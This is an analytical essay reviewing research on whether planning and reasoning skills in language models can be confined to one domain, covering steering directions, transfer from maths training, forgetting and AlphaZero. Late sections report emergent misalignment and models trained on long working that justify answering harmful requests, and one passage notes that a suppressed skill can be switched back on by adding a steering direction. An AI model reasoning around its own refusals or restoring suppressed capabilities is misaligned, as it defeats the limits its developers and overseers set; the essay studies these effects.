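Some researchers claim to have found something much more general, a single direction for reasoning in any subject. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, collected questions that require working out and questions that require only recall. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted a large set of exam questions in many subjects into the two kinds. Hong and colleagues added school maths problems in several languages on one side, and factual questions and a Chinese humanities exam on the other. They then subtracted the average activations for one kind from those for the other:

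$$r = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{x \in D_R} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_M|}\sum_{x \in D_M} h(x)$$

In four models of 7 to 9 billion weights, a direction in a layer's output at the last token of a question separated reasoning questions from memory questions. The same direction separated them in physics and history, and in English and Chinese. Programming problems fell near the border, which fits the view that they need both reasoning and memory.

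Hong and colleagues then steered the models by adding a direction $r$ to the activations $h(x)$ while each model ran. This gives $h(x) + \alpha r$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the behaviour changes, adding the direction is enough to cause that change in that model, whether or not the model normally uses the direction that way. Positive steering raised scores on the reasoning questions by up to 15.5 percentage points, though most gains were much smaller and one was zero. Negative steering raised scores on the memory questions by up to 12.6 points. With stronger negative steering, accuracy fell further on maths problems with new numbers than on the well-known originals, which the models may have partly memorised.

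This is some evidence that models handle recall and reasoning differently, whatever the subject, and so that knowledge and skill are distinct inside the network as well as in theory. But $r$ seems to control whether, or perhaps how much, the model works an answer out instead of recalling it. It is very unlikely to be the skill of reasoning itself, because Hong and colleagues measured it at the end of the question, before the model had produced any of its answer, and a single direction can't encode the details of long division or of a valid syllogism.

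Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) argue for a similar view of reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, they propose that a base model, which has only been through pretraining, can already perform the individual reasoning steps, and that the later training mainly teaches it when to perform them. This differs from the usual assumption that the later training teaches models to reason.

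To test this, they used an algorithm to sort 430,122 sentences of reasoning models' working, which includes steps such as checking a result, backtracking and setting a subgoal, into a small number of categories. For each category, they searched for a direction that makes a base model produce sentences of that type. The base model then generates the text, while a reasoning model processes the same text and selects the direction to add. On a set of competition maths problems, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 63.4% alone and 84.4% with steering. The reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 86.4%, so steering closed 91% of the gap while affecting only 12% of the tokens. On easier school maths, the best result closed 82% of a gap of only 2.2 points.

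Much of the gain came from a single all-purpose direction that Venhoff and colleagues also added, which captures the general style of a reasoning model's answers, such as fuller explanations. That direction alone brought the score to 76.8%, nearly two thirds of the improvement. Randomising the timing of the other directions gave a score of 77.8%, and replacing them with random directions gave 77.2%, so the right step at the right time added about seven points. The reasoning model also did more than set the timing. At each steered token, the system tried several strengths and kept the result to which the reasoning model gave the highest probability, which could let some of that model's skill into the answer.

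Results for a smaller model suggest that training sometimes adds much more than timing. On the competition problems, steering raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 27.8% to 29.6%, while a version trained on a reasoning model's output scored 79.8%. If the base model already had the skill and lacked only the timing, steering should have helped much more. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that the steering directions may be less clean in smaller models. It seems at least as likely that steering worked as intended but the base model had little skill for it to trigger.

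Weights are another place to look for a general reasoning skill. *Reasoning Vectors* subtracts one set of weights from another, and *Reasoning Vectors* (2025) reports the results of adding the difference to compatible models:

$$v = \theta_{\text{RL}} - \theta_{\text{SFT}}$$

The vector $v = \theta_{\text{RL}} - \theta_{\text{SFT}}$ is the difference between the weights of a model after reinforcement learning (RL) and those of its counterpart after supervised fine-tuning. Adding $v$ to a model's weights improved performance, and subtracting it cut accuracy on school maths problems by 11.8%. A vector from training on mathematics also improved code generation, so at least some of what a model gains from RL on mathematics is useful for code. Unlike a direction in one layer's activations, $v$ can alter any weight in the network, so it could encode new skills as well as a switch that turns on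 existing ones. The experiment doesn't show which of these it contains.

A general switch would not help the company much. Erasing it would make the model worse at code as well as at deals. The company could instead train the model to turn the switch on for code and off for commerce, but that would only suppress the skill. Anyone with the weights and a few thousand questions could compute a direction like the one Hong and colleagues found, and add it while the model runs to turn the switch back on.

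### Planning a few words ahead

Evidence about planning is scarcer, partly because other things are easily mistaken for it. Several researchers have trained probes to predict a model's later words from its current activations and taken success as a sign of planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) object that even a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6 would pass that test. They set two conditions for latent planning, which is planning without writing the plan down. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or idea that causes it to produce that word (forward planning), and the same representation must cause it to produce earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning).

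Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", a model must already represent the noun that follows. The researchers tried such sentences on models from the Qwen-3 family. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, always chose "a". The smallest model to choose "an" more than 80% of the time had 14 billion weights.

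To see how, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, extra networks that translate the activity of a layer's neurons into a longer list of features, most of them zero at any moment and each ideally representing one idea. The model with 14 billion weights had features for accounting that were active before the article and made "an" more likely. When the researchers switched off features like these, the models did worse at choosing "an". When they multiplied the features' values by five in cases where a model had failed, it did much better. This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, so the smaller models had the beginnings of the same mechanism.

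Writing rhyming couplets requires planning further ahead. The larger models rhymed more than half the time, and changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the last word of the second. But the words leading up to the new rhyme did not suit it any better than the original words had. The models represented the sound they needed to rhyme with, but mostly did not choose earlier words to lead up to it. Earlier researchers had found such planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which followed a line about a carrot with one that led up to "rabbit".

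Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models acquire planning "piecemeal", one kind of task at a time, with common and useful cases first. The circuits for different tasks have a similar outline, but the model does not use a single circuit for all the tasks. Of the interpretability evidence, this is the closest to the picture of many circuits and the most encouraging for confinement. If a model can learn to plan for grammatical articles without learning to plan for rhymes, it might also learn to plan repairs without becoming able to plan deals.

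It would be risky to rely on that, because these models were only beginning to plan, and a skill that looks piecemeal at first may become more unified later. Ordinary pretraining also puts little pressure on a model to plan, because the training text supplies the correct next word even after a bad choice. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that RL may create more pressure, since the model then has to continue from its own mistakes. A code-repair model would get a great deal of RL training.

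The plans that worry the company are also much longer than a line of verse, and a model would probably write most of them out as it worked. Written plans seem to depend on a few operations that suit almost any subject, such as setting a subgoal, checking a result and backing up after a mistake. Venhoff and colleagues derived their directions from written reasoning about exam questions in many subjects, which suggests that these operations are general. But they tested the directions only on mathematics, so it is unclear whether the direction that makes a model backtrack in a proof would also make it withdraw a bad offer.

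## How far reasoning trained in one domain carries into others

Developers make most specialists by training a general model further on one domain, with SFT or RL. To make a code-repair model, for example, a company would give a general model thousands of bug reports and reward patches that pass the tests. The model starts with everything it learned in pretraining, including some ability to plan, so it will end up narrow only if the new training weakens its abilities in other domains. The training could also strengthen those abilities, so that a model trained on debugging gets better at negotiation.

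### Training on mathematics alone

Most of the controlled experiments train on mathematics because its answers are easy to check. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model with 14 billion weights, on 47,000 maths problems. Two copies learned by SFT from a larger model's correct solutions, one from solutions with long exploratory working and the other from short solutions. The third learned by RL, with a reward for each correct final answer.

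Huan and colleagues then tested the copies on four sets of maths problems, four other reasoning tests, and four tests that need little reasoning, such as following formatting instructions.

| Test | Base model | SFT, long working | SFT, short working | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (average of four) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
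| Healthcare exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| Average of the four tests above | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning (average of four) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

Two of the averages that Huan and colleagues print do not match their rows, so the table gives recomputed values. They print 60.0 for RL on the four other reasoning tests, but the scores average 51.0, and they print 45.2 for SFT with short working, but the scores average 44.1. The larger error is probably a typo, because they also list RL's lead over SFT as 5.1 points, which fits 51.0 far better than 60.0.

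RL raised scores on every group of tests. SFT raised scores in maths and science but lowered them in code, and lowered them even more on tasks that need little reasoning. Huan and colleagues found a similar split in a wider survey, mostly of other developers' models. On average, all nine SFT models got worse at the tasks that need little reasoning, while five of the six RL models got better.

The planning score rose by 55 to 59 points under every method, more than any other score in the experiment. Taken at face value, this suggests that training on algebra turns a very poor planner into a decent one, which would make planning very hard to confine.

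### How much of the planning gain is format

The base model could probably plan better than its score of 10.7% on *ACPBench* suggests. Huan and colleagues used only the test's multiple-choice questions, which have four options each, so guessing would score 25%. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025) wrote the test from formal descriptions of 13 small worlds, such as a ferry that carries one car at a time. The questions cover seven parts of planning, including whether an action is possible, what it would change, whether a sequence of actions reaches the goal, and which steps a plan could do without.

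Weak planning cannot explain a score so far below chance. The base model almost certainly gave its answers in a form that the scoring program could not read, perhaps because it kept writing after it had answered. Any training that teaches a model to work through a question and finish with a clear answer would raise such a score, even if it taught nothing about planning.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the same base model with their own set-up, and it scored 54.3% on ACPBench. After RL on nearly the same maths problems it scored 66.1%, and after SFT 61.8%. These gains of 12 and 8 points are a much better guide to carry-over than Huan and colleagues' gains of 55 to 59. (ACPBench also has yes-or-no questions, on which guessing scores 50%. If Cheng and colleagues included them, that would account for some of the higher base score, but not for the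 other score's being below chance.)

The wider survey by Huan and colleagues supports this reading. Seven of the models started from versions that could already follow instructions, and so had learned how to answer a question. Further reasoning training changed their ACPBench scores by between −21 and +11 points, with a median change of only +3.5.

Format probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, though. After RL on maths, the base version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 86.1%, while the developer's instruction-following version scored 72.1%. Both models could answer in the expected format, so at least part of the difference is probably real skill. For Qwen3-14B, a reasonable guess is that maths training added about ten points of planning ability and revealed about forty that the base model already had. Those forty points matter just as much to the company, because a user could reveal them too.

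### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues summarise carry-over with a Transferability Index (TI). For each test $b$, they divide the gain by the base model's score, and then average the results over the $n_g$ tests in group $g$:

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{b \in g}\frac{R_b^{\text{trained}} - R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}}, \qquad \text{TI}_{\text{other}} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta_{\text{other}}}{\Delta_{\text{maths}}}$$

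Here $R_b$ is a model's score on the test. An index of 100 means scores on the other reasoning tests improved by the same fraction as in maths, and a negative index means they fell.

Dividing by the base score gives much more weight to tests where the base model did badly. Relative to the base scores, RL raised science by 35%, code by 37%, healthcare by 7% and ACPBench by 511%. These gains average 148%, compared with 176% for maths, so the index is about 84. If the base model had scored 54.3% on ACPBench, as it did for Cheng and colleagues, the same final score would have been a gain of only 20%.

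| Training | TI with ACPBench | TI without ACPBench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, long working | 85.7 | −0.5 |
| SFT, short working | 741.5 | −24.9 |
| RL | 83.9 | 15.0 |

ACPBench accounts for all of the apparent carry-over from SFT and most of it from RL. These values are calculated from the individual scores. Huan and colleagues report 68.6 for SFT with long working and 79.6 for RL, but their formula does not produce those figures. Their figure of 741.5 is correct.

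The index value of 741.5 comes from the copy that improved least at maths, the one trained by SFT with short working. Its maths scores rose by an average of only 18%, and dividing by such a small number makes any change elsewhere look huge. The separate scores are more informative than the index, and they show that RL on maths carried over modestly to science and code.

### The same training on two models

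Cheng and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that could already follow instructions, using the same maths problems and RL method as for Qwen3-14B-Base. Both models improved at maths, but on 8 of 14 tests outside maths, one improved and the other got worse.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
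| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Programming contests (CodeContests) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Calling software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |

A developer therefore can't assume that maths training will carry over as far in one model as it did in another. The ACPBench row also fits the idea that much of Qwen's gain came from learning the answer format, since Gemma had less to learn about answering questions and ended up slightly worse.

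BoxNet is a harder test of planning because the model has to write a whole plan, such as a series of moves that brings coloured boxes to their targets. Maths training raised Qwen's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9%. Given 1,024 attempts at each of 100 problems, Qwen solved 51 at least once, up from 34 before the training. Gemma's success rate fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, but the number of problems it solved at least once rose from 16 to 30.

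Training raised Gemma's successes on one of those problems from 0 to 749 in 1,024 attempts. The problem involved delivering three boxes, and the blue one had to pass through a neighbouring square before going to its target. Cheng and colleagues compared a pair of answers in which the original model delivered only the red box, while the trained model delivered all three and included the detour. Both answers were in the required format, so the difference was in the plan. This is limited evidence, but it is some of the clearest that training on maths can improve planning.

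Adding 5,000 coding problems to the maths training data strengthened the effect. Qwen then scored 72.1% on ACPBench and 11.2% on BoxNet, and it solved 67 of the 100 BoxNet problems at least once. This is discouraging for a company that would train its model almost entirely on code.

### Choosing a strategy, then carrying it out

To explain why the same training helps some tasks and harms others, Cheng and colleagues describe a model's answer as the result of two stages. Given a problem $x$, the model picks a strategy $z$, such as searching through cases, and then uses it to produce an answer $y$:

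$$\pi(z, y \mid x) = \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

Each $\pi$ is a probability. RL on maths makes strategies that work on maths problems more likely, and Theorem 4.1 of the paper describes what then happens on a new problem $x'$. Each strategy gets a support score, which adds up the training problems it can solve, weighted by their overlap with the new problem:

$$s(z) = \sum_i c(x', x_i)\,\mathbb{1}[z \text{ can solve } x_i]$$

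The overlap $c(x', x_i)$ measures how similarly the model represents the new problem and training problem $i$. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of strategies that tie for the highest support. If training continues to its limit, with only a vanishing penalty for departing from the base model $\pi_0$, the strategies in $\mathcal{S}$ keep their original proportions and all others drop to zero:

$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(z \mid x') = \frac{\pi_0(z \mid x')}{\sum_{k \in \mathcal{S}} \pi_0(k \mid x')} \quad \text{for } z \in \mathcal{S}$$

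Suppose the base model answers immediately with probability 0.5, searches step by step with probability 0.3, and sets up equations with probability 0.2. Two training problems each have an overlap of 0.5 with the new one. Searching and setting up equations each solve both training problems, but answering immediately solves neither. The support scores are 0 for answering immediately and 1 for each of the others, so $\mathcal{S}$ contains searching and setting up equations, whose base probabilities add up to 0.5. After training, the model searches with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, sets up equations with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and never answers immediately.

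The training raises the chance of picking a working strategy from 0.3 to 0.6 when the new problem is a planning puzzle that only search can solve. The same training also causes forgetting, so the chance falls from 0.5 to 0 when the problem requires a single immediate reply.

Cheng and colleagues found a real case much like the second one. Given a prompt for facts about axolotls, the base model correctly made one call to a search tool. After maths training, the model made the same call, then invented further conversation and repeated the call, so its response was marked wrong on the test.

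They also compared the strategies Qwen used before and after RL, sampling 16 answers from each version to each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the theory would suggest. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers. The base model might have produced those strategies in a larger sample, or training might have taught some of them. The theory cannot represent new strategies because it assumes a fixed list of them. It also assumes that the model's representations of problems stay fixed and that the training problems don't overlap, so it gives a simplified picture of RL.

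Even so, the picture is useful for thinking about code repair, where training would constantly reward working through consequences. If negotiation problems overlap with code problems, the model will also use this strategy more in negotiations. If the overlap is zero, the training favors no strategy over another in negotiations, and the model negotiates exactly as it did before. The training would make the model work through consequences less in negotiations only if the overlap were negative, which would be a strange way for a model to represent two problems that call for similar reasoning.

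### SFT, RL and the choice of examples

In this theory, SFT has a narrower effect than RL because it strengthens only the strategies the teacher demonstrated, while RL strengthens every strategy that earns a reward. In the example above, if the teacher solved both training problems with equations, the student would learn to use equations every time. Search would drop from 0.3 to 0, and the student would fail the planning puzzle even though search also works on the training problems.

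This fits the results of Huan and colleagues, and *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports a similar gap between SFT and RL for a model with 4 billion weights. But in these experiments, the SFT models often saw far fewer solutions than the RL models. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, matched the number of solutions. Their RL run on maths raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on twelve other reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on about 15,000 correct solutions, one per problem, did worse. SFT did about as well as RL when they matched the RL run by using about 138,000 solutions, including wrong ones. It did better than RL when a tenth of the solutions came from a stronger model.

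Hou and colleagues attribute this to rare solution methods, which a small set of examples tends to miss. If they are right, a builder could limit carry-over by demonstrating only one method. But debugging requires many methods, so a code model trained on only one would perform poorly.

How far reasoning carries over also depends on how long the model is trained. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 maths solutions with long working. After one pass through the solutions, the model had gained little on some other tests and got worse on several. After eight passes, it beat the base model on all nine tests they list, including code (37.5% to 55.1%), science (44.1% to 63.3%) and following instructions (64.2% to 68.9%). Huan and colleagues stopped SFT after one and a half passes, so they may have tested their models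 near the low point of a temporary drop in performance.

### Skill without subject matter

Ren and colleagues also separated skill from knowledge more cleanly than most experiments do. They trained the same base model on Countdown, a game where the player uses basic arithmetic to combine a few given numbers into a target. Solving it takes trial and error, checking and backtracking, but hardly any knowledge. For comparison, they trained another copy on varied maths problems with tidy solutions that showed no exploratory working.

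| Test | Base model | Countdown, with exploration | Varied maths, without exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 14.7 | 41.7 | 17.0 |
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5 | 43.8 | 40.3 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 44.1 | 53.0 | 48.3 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 61.8 | 65.4 | 69.1 |

Both copies learned how to present an answer, so format does not explain why the copy trained on Countdown did better on the first three tests. Practice at searching and backtracking seems to have carried over from a toy game to competition maths, and to a lesser extent to code and science. Training on the varied problems helped more on the test that depends most on knowledge.

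Carry-over depended on the strength of the model. Training on Countdown did little for the maths scores of InternLM2.5-20B, a weaker model despite its larger size. When Ren and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the full maths solutions, the smallest gained almost nothing and the largest gained the most. A company would start from the strongest model it could get, where carry-over would probably be greatest.

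Training on code also carried over to maths. A copy trained only on coding problems scored 60.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 66.0% for the copy trained on maths. Its improvement was nearly nine tenths as large as the one from maths training.

Reasoning training carries into some domains more readily than others. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), RL on any one of maths, science, logic or puzzles raised a small Qwen model's score on one maths test by about 20 points. Its scores on logic and puzzles rose mainly with training on logic and puzzles. How well training carries into maths is therefore a poor guide to how well it carries into negotiation, which may be harder to improve by training on other domains.

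Kokel and colleagues tested planning more directly. They fine-tuned a code model with 8 billion weights on planning questions about eight of ACPBench's worlds and tested it on the other five. Its multiple-choice score there rose from 17.0% to 70.9%. The starting score is again below chance, but showing the original model two worked examples raised its score only to 31.4%, so most of the improvement probably came from more than learning the answer format. The model improved less reliably at writing complete plans. On a separate test, its score rose from 24 to 44 for stacking blocks but only from 14 to 15 for logistics, although its training had covered both.

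*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that reasoning stays in the domain where it was trained. It tests models on the same planning problems written in English, as Python code and as graphs. The English version describes a recipe whose steps take different amounts of time, some of them able to run in parallel, and the model must find the shortest total time. Models with 1 to 8 billion parameters were trained on one form and tested on all three. Those trained on code or graphs did well on the form they were trained on, but this ability did not reliably carry over to English, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

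That is close to what the company wants, a planning procedure that works in code and fails in prose. But the graph training evidently taught the model something it could use once it saw some English examples. A model with 1.5 billion weights that trained for 40 steps on graphs and then 40 on English solved 78.2% of the English problems, while one trained on English for all 80 steps solved 69.8%. Lin and colleagues also did not try larger models, because those solve the English problems reasonably well without extra training.

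### Why forgetting is not confinement

SFT is an unreliable way to make a specialist because the builder does not choose which abilities outside the training domain it damages. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, SFT on maths cut the score for following instructions from 69.2% to about 42% and made the models worse at code, while their planning scores rose. A company building a coding specialist would want to keep instruction following and coding, and lose planning.

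Much of this forgetting also looks like a change of habit rather than a loss of knowledge. Huan and colleagues asked their models to repeat a request for a resignation email and then write it. The RL model wrote a good email. The SFT model listed a polite greeting, a leaving date and a note of thanks as things to include, but then went back and forth over the instructions for thousands of words and never wrote the email.

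Some scores are too low for lost ability to explain. After SFT, Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model scored 0.0% on a yes-or-no test of spotting false statements, where random guessing would score about 50%. It also scored 0.0% on a science test that capped the length of answers, so its long reasoning may have used up the space.

Abilities that seem to disappear often come back. In the experiments by Ren and colleagues, more of the same maths training reversed the early losses. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with facts in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. As a model learned new facts, its recall of old ones collapsed, recovered while training continued on the new facts alone, and then gradually declined for good. They conclude that fine-tuning first makes old facts harder to recall and erases them more slowly. Because they studied factual knowledge, it remains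 unclear whether a planning skill would fade in the same way.

Other researchers are developing ways to restore abilities that models lose during fine-tuning. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) describes a model that became better at medicine and drastically worse at maths, and it proposes a repair that needs only the weights from before and after fine-tuning. *HyperRepair* (2026) adds a small repair network beside the fine-tuned weights to recover general abilities while keeping the new specialism. Developers want such tools because forgetting is usually a nuisance, but the tools would also help anyone trying to restore negotiating skills to a model specialised for code. If the original general model is public, that person can use it instead.

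### Changes in conduct

Narrow training can also change how a model behaves in general. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, though its form depends on the training data and its cause remains disputed. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is broad but uneven across questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it but found that it depends heavily on superficial features of the training data, and that much of the reported ease of reversing it came from differences in answer length.

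Harmless training data can also have side effects. When Ren and colleagues trained models on maths solutions with long working, the models became more willing to answer harmful requests. They often justified answering, for example by reasoning that the answer would serve an educational purpose. Such justifications appeared in 67% of responses to harmful requests after this training, compared with 31% after training on the same problems without the long working and 6% in the base model. Ren and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles and treated their own refusals as obstacles too.

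## Training from scratch on one domain

A network that starts from random weights has no earlier abilities that new training could strengthen or a user could restore. If all its training data comes from one domain, it should be able to do only that domain's tasks. This is the simplest way to build a specialist, and in some domains it has produced systems that plan far better than any person.

### A planner that only plays chess

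The clearest case is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes training separate copies for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The chess copy began with the rules and random weights, and its training used no human games. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and later won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match against it.

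AlphaZero chooses moves by what they will lead to, so it has planning skill, at least for chess. It combines a neural network with a search. The network $f_\theta$ takes a board position $s$ and returns a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a forecast of the result, $v$, which runs from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The search then plays out possible continuations. It favours moves that it has tried rarely, that the network considers likely, and that have led to positions with good forecasts. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 of these simulations before each move and turned the number of times it had tried each option into a new set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. It played both sides of every game in this way. Once a game had ended with result $z$, training adjusted the weights $\theta$ to reduce

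$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises bad forecasts, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. The network learns to guess immediately what the search found by working through the consequences of moves, so the next search starts from better guesses. The copy trained on chess repeated this over 44 million games.

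This planning is limited to chess for three reasons. First, the search needs a simulator, and AlphaZero uses the rules of chess, which determine the exact position after any move and who has won. No program does the same for a business decision such as a merger. Second, the input is a stack of 119 grids, each the size of a chessboard, that record the last eight positions and a few facts such as which side may still castle. It has no place for text such as a briefing about a supplier. Third, the output is a probability for each of 4,672 chess moves (64 starting squares times 73 ways to move), and the program sets the illegal ones to zero.

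The search procedure is not specific to chess. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm for all three games with almost the same settings, and anyone who could write a simulator of negotiation could use that algorithm to train a fourth copy. But that would be a new training run, and it would not need anything from the chess copy. The chess copy mostly learned which moves are worth examining. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, so much of its strength must have come from that judgement.

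In AlphaZero, people wrote the general part of planning as a short procedure, and the learned part concerns a single game. A language model learns both parts from the same text and stores them in the same weights, so a developer can't simply remove the simulator.

### General models at the same games

Language models also play chess, but much less well than specialized programs. *LLM CHESS* (2025) rated a range of them on chess.com's scale, where the average player has a rating of about 611 and the world's best has 2,839. Only one model, OpenAI's o3 on a low reasoning setting, was rated above the average player. Chess programs passed the best humans decades ago, so they were far ahead of all the language models tested.

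*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had leading models from February 2026 play chess against one another. Each model received the position and the earlier moves as text and had to reply with a legal move, with three retries if it failed. The weaker models made more illegal moves as a game went on, which AlphaZero cannot do. Stronger general models have appeared since, and the gap may have narrowed. The contest also allowed no outside tools. A general model that can run software could download a chess engine and play at the specialist's level, so a specialist's lead in its own domain does little to stop general systems from competing there.

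The same models also played poker, and their order changed.

| Model | Chess rating (weakest model = 0) | Poker winnings (big blinds per 100 hands) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | +5.5 |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 |

The models that were best at chess lost money at poker, which would be unlikely if each model used a single planning skill for everything. The table is therefore evidence for many separate circuits. The evidence is weak because poker also requires bluffing and a sense of risk, and because the two Gemini models came first again in Werewolf, a game of persuasion and deceit.

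### Proteins and roads

Some scientific systems are narrower than a chess program, such as those that predict how a protein folds from its amino acid sequence. *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines* (Lu, Abbeel and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of this task in which a model reads up to 1,024 amino acids of 25 types and picks one of 1,195 folds. A model with those inputs and outputs cannot negotiate and doesn't need to plan.

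A specialist whose inputs and outputs are limited to one domain doesn't necessarily outperform an adapted general model there. Lu and colleagues took GPT-2, which was trained on ordinary text, and kept its attention and feedforward layers fixed while training new input and output layers for proteins. The adapted model classified 12.7% of protein folds correctly, compared with 9% for a published transformer trained only on the task. The two networks differed in size and both were tiny by current standards, so the result doesn't show which kind of system leads in protein science in 2026.

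Driving also has a fixed set of actions, since the system can only steer, accelerate and brake. But no fixed rules determine what a cyclist will do next, so a simulator can only approximate real traffic, and the system has to learn how people behave. Even merging into a busy lane involves some negotiation with other drivers, which the system can do only by steering and changing speed.

### When the parts have to come first

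Training on one domain sometimes fails even when the domain is simple to describe. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy problem called compositional multitask sparse parity. A network reads a string of bits and must say whether the number of ones at certain positions is odd (answer 1) or even (answer 0). The string starts with one control bit for each task, and the rest are task bits. Each task uses positions among the task bits that no other task uses, and the network has to discover them. When one control bit is on, the network must solve the corresponding task. When several are on, it must solve a composite task by finding whether the total number of ones across all those tasks' positions is odd or even.

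For example, suppose there are three control bits and nine task bits, and the task bits are 101110110. Task A uses positions 1, 4 and 8, task B uses 2, 5 and 9, and task C uses 3, 6 and 7.

| Control bits | Task | Bits that count | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 010 | B | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 001 | C | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 111 | A, B and C together | all nine | 6 | 0 |

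The parity of all nine bits equals the parity of the three separate answers (1, 1 and 0), so a network that can already do A, B and C only has to combine three bits to get the last answer.

In the main experiment, four simple tasks each used a different four of the 64 task bits, and a composite task used all 16 of those bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on equal shares of all five tasks. Within two billion examples, 27 of the 40 learned the composite task, most of them within 200 million. They trained another 40 networks on the composite task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. Training on the simple tasks therefore more than made up for the composite task being only a fifth of the mixed data.

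The composite task is hard to learn directly because there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, compared with 635,376 ways to choose four. Training also can't approach the solution gradually, because a network that uses only 15 of the 16 correct positions is right exactly half the time, the same as guessing.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks compute the simple parities in their first hidden layer and combine them in the second. In support of this, networks with two hidden layers learned the composite task much faster than those with one, and somewhat more often (27 of 40 compared with 19). But the explanation is incomplete, because the simple tasks also helped networks with a single hidden layer, which have no later layer in which to combine the parts.

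None of this would happen if the tasks were independent. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, analysed an older version of the problem that has no composite tasks. In their simplified model, a network's strength at skill $k$ after training time $T$ is

$$\frac{R_k(T)}{S} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{S}{R_k(0)} - 1\right)e^{-2\eta P_k S T}}$$

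Here $S$ is full strength, $R_k(0)$ is the small strength at the start, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $P_k$ is the share of the training data that exercises the skill. The other skills affect the formula only through $P_k$. Dropping them would raise $P_k$ to 1, and the network would learn the wanted skill sooner. With one added constant, fitted to a single skill, the model predicted quite well when a real two-layer network would learn each of five skills.

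Whether one domain is enough therefore depends on whether its skills build on simpler ones that rarely appear on their own in its data. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear how strong the effect is in real domains. AlphaZero learned chess from chess alone, even though the game's skills surely build on one another. Self-play probably supplied the easy lessons, because early in training AlphaZero's opponent was as weak as it was.

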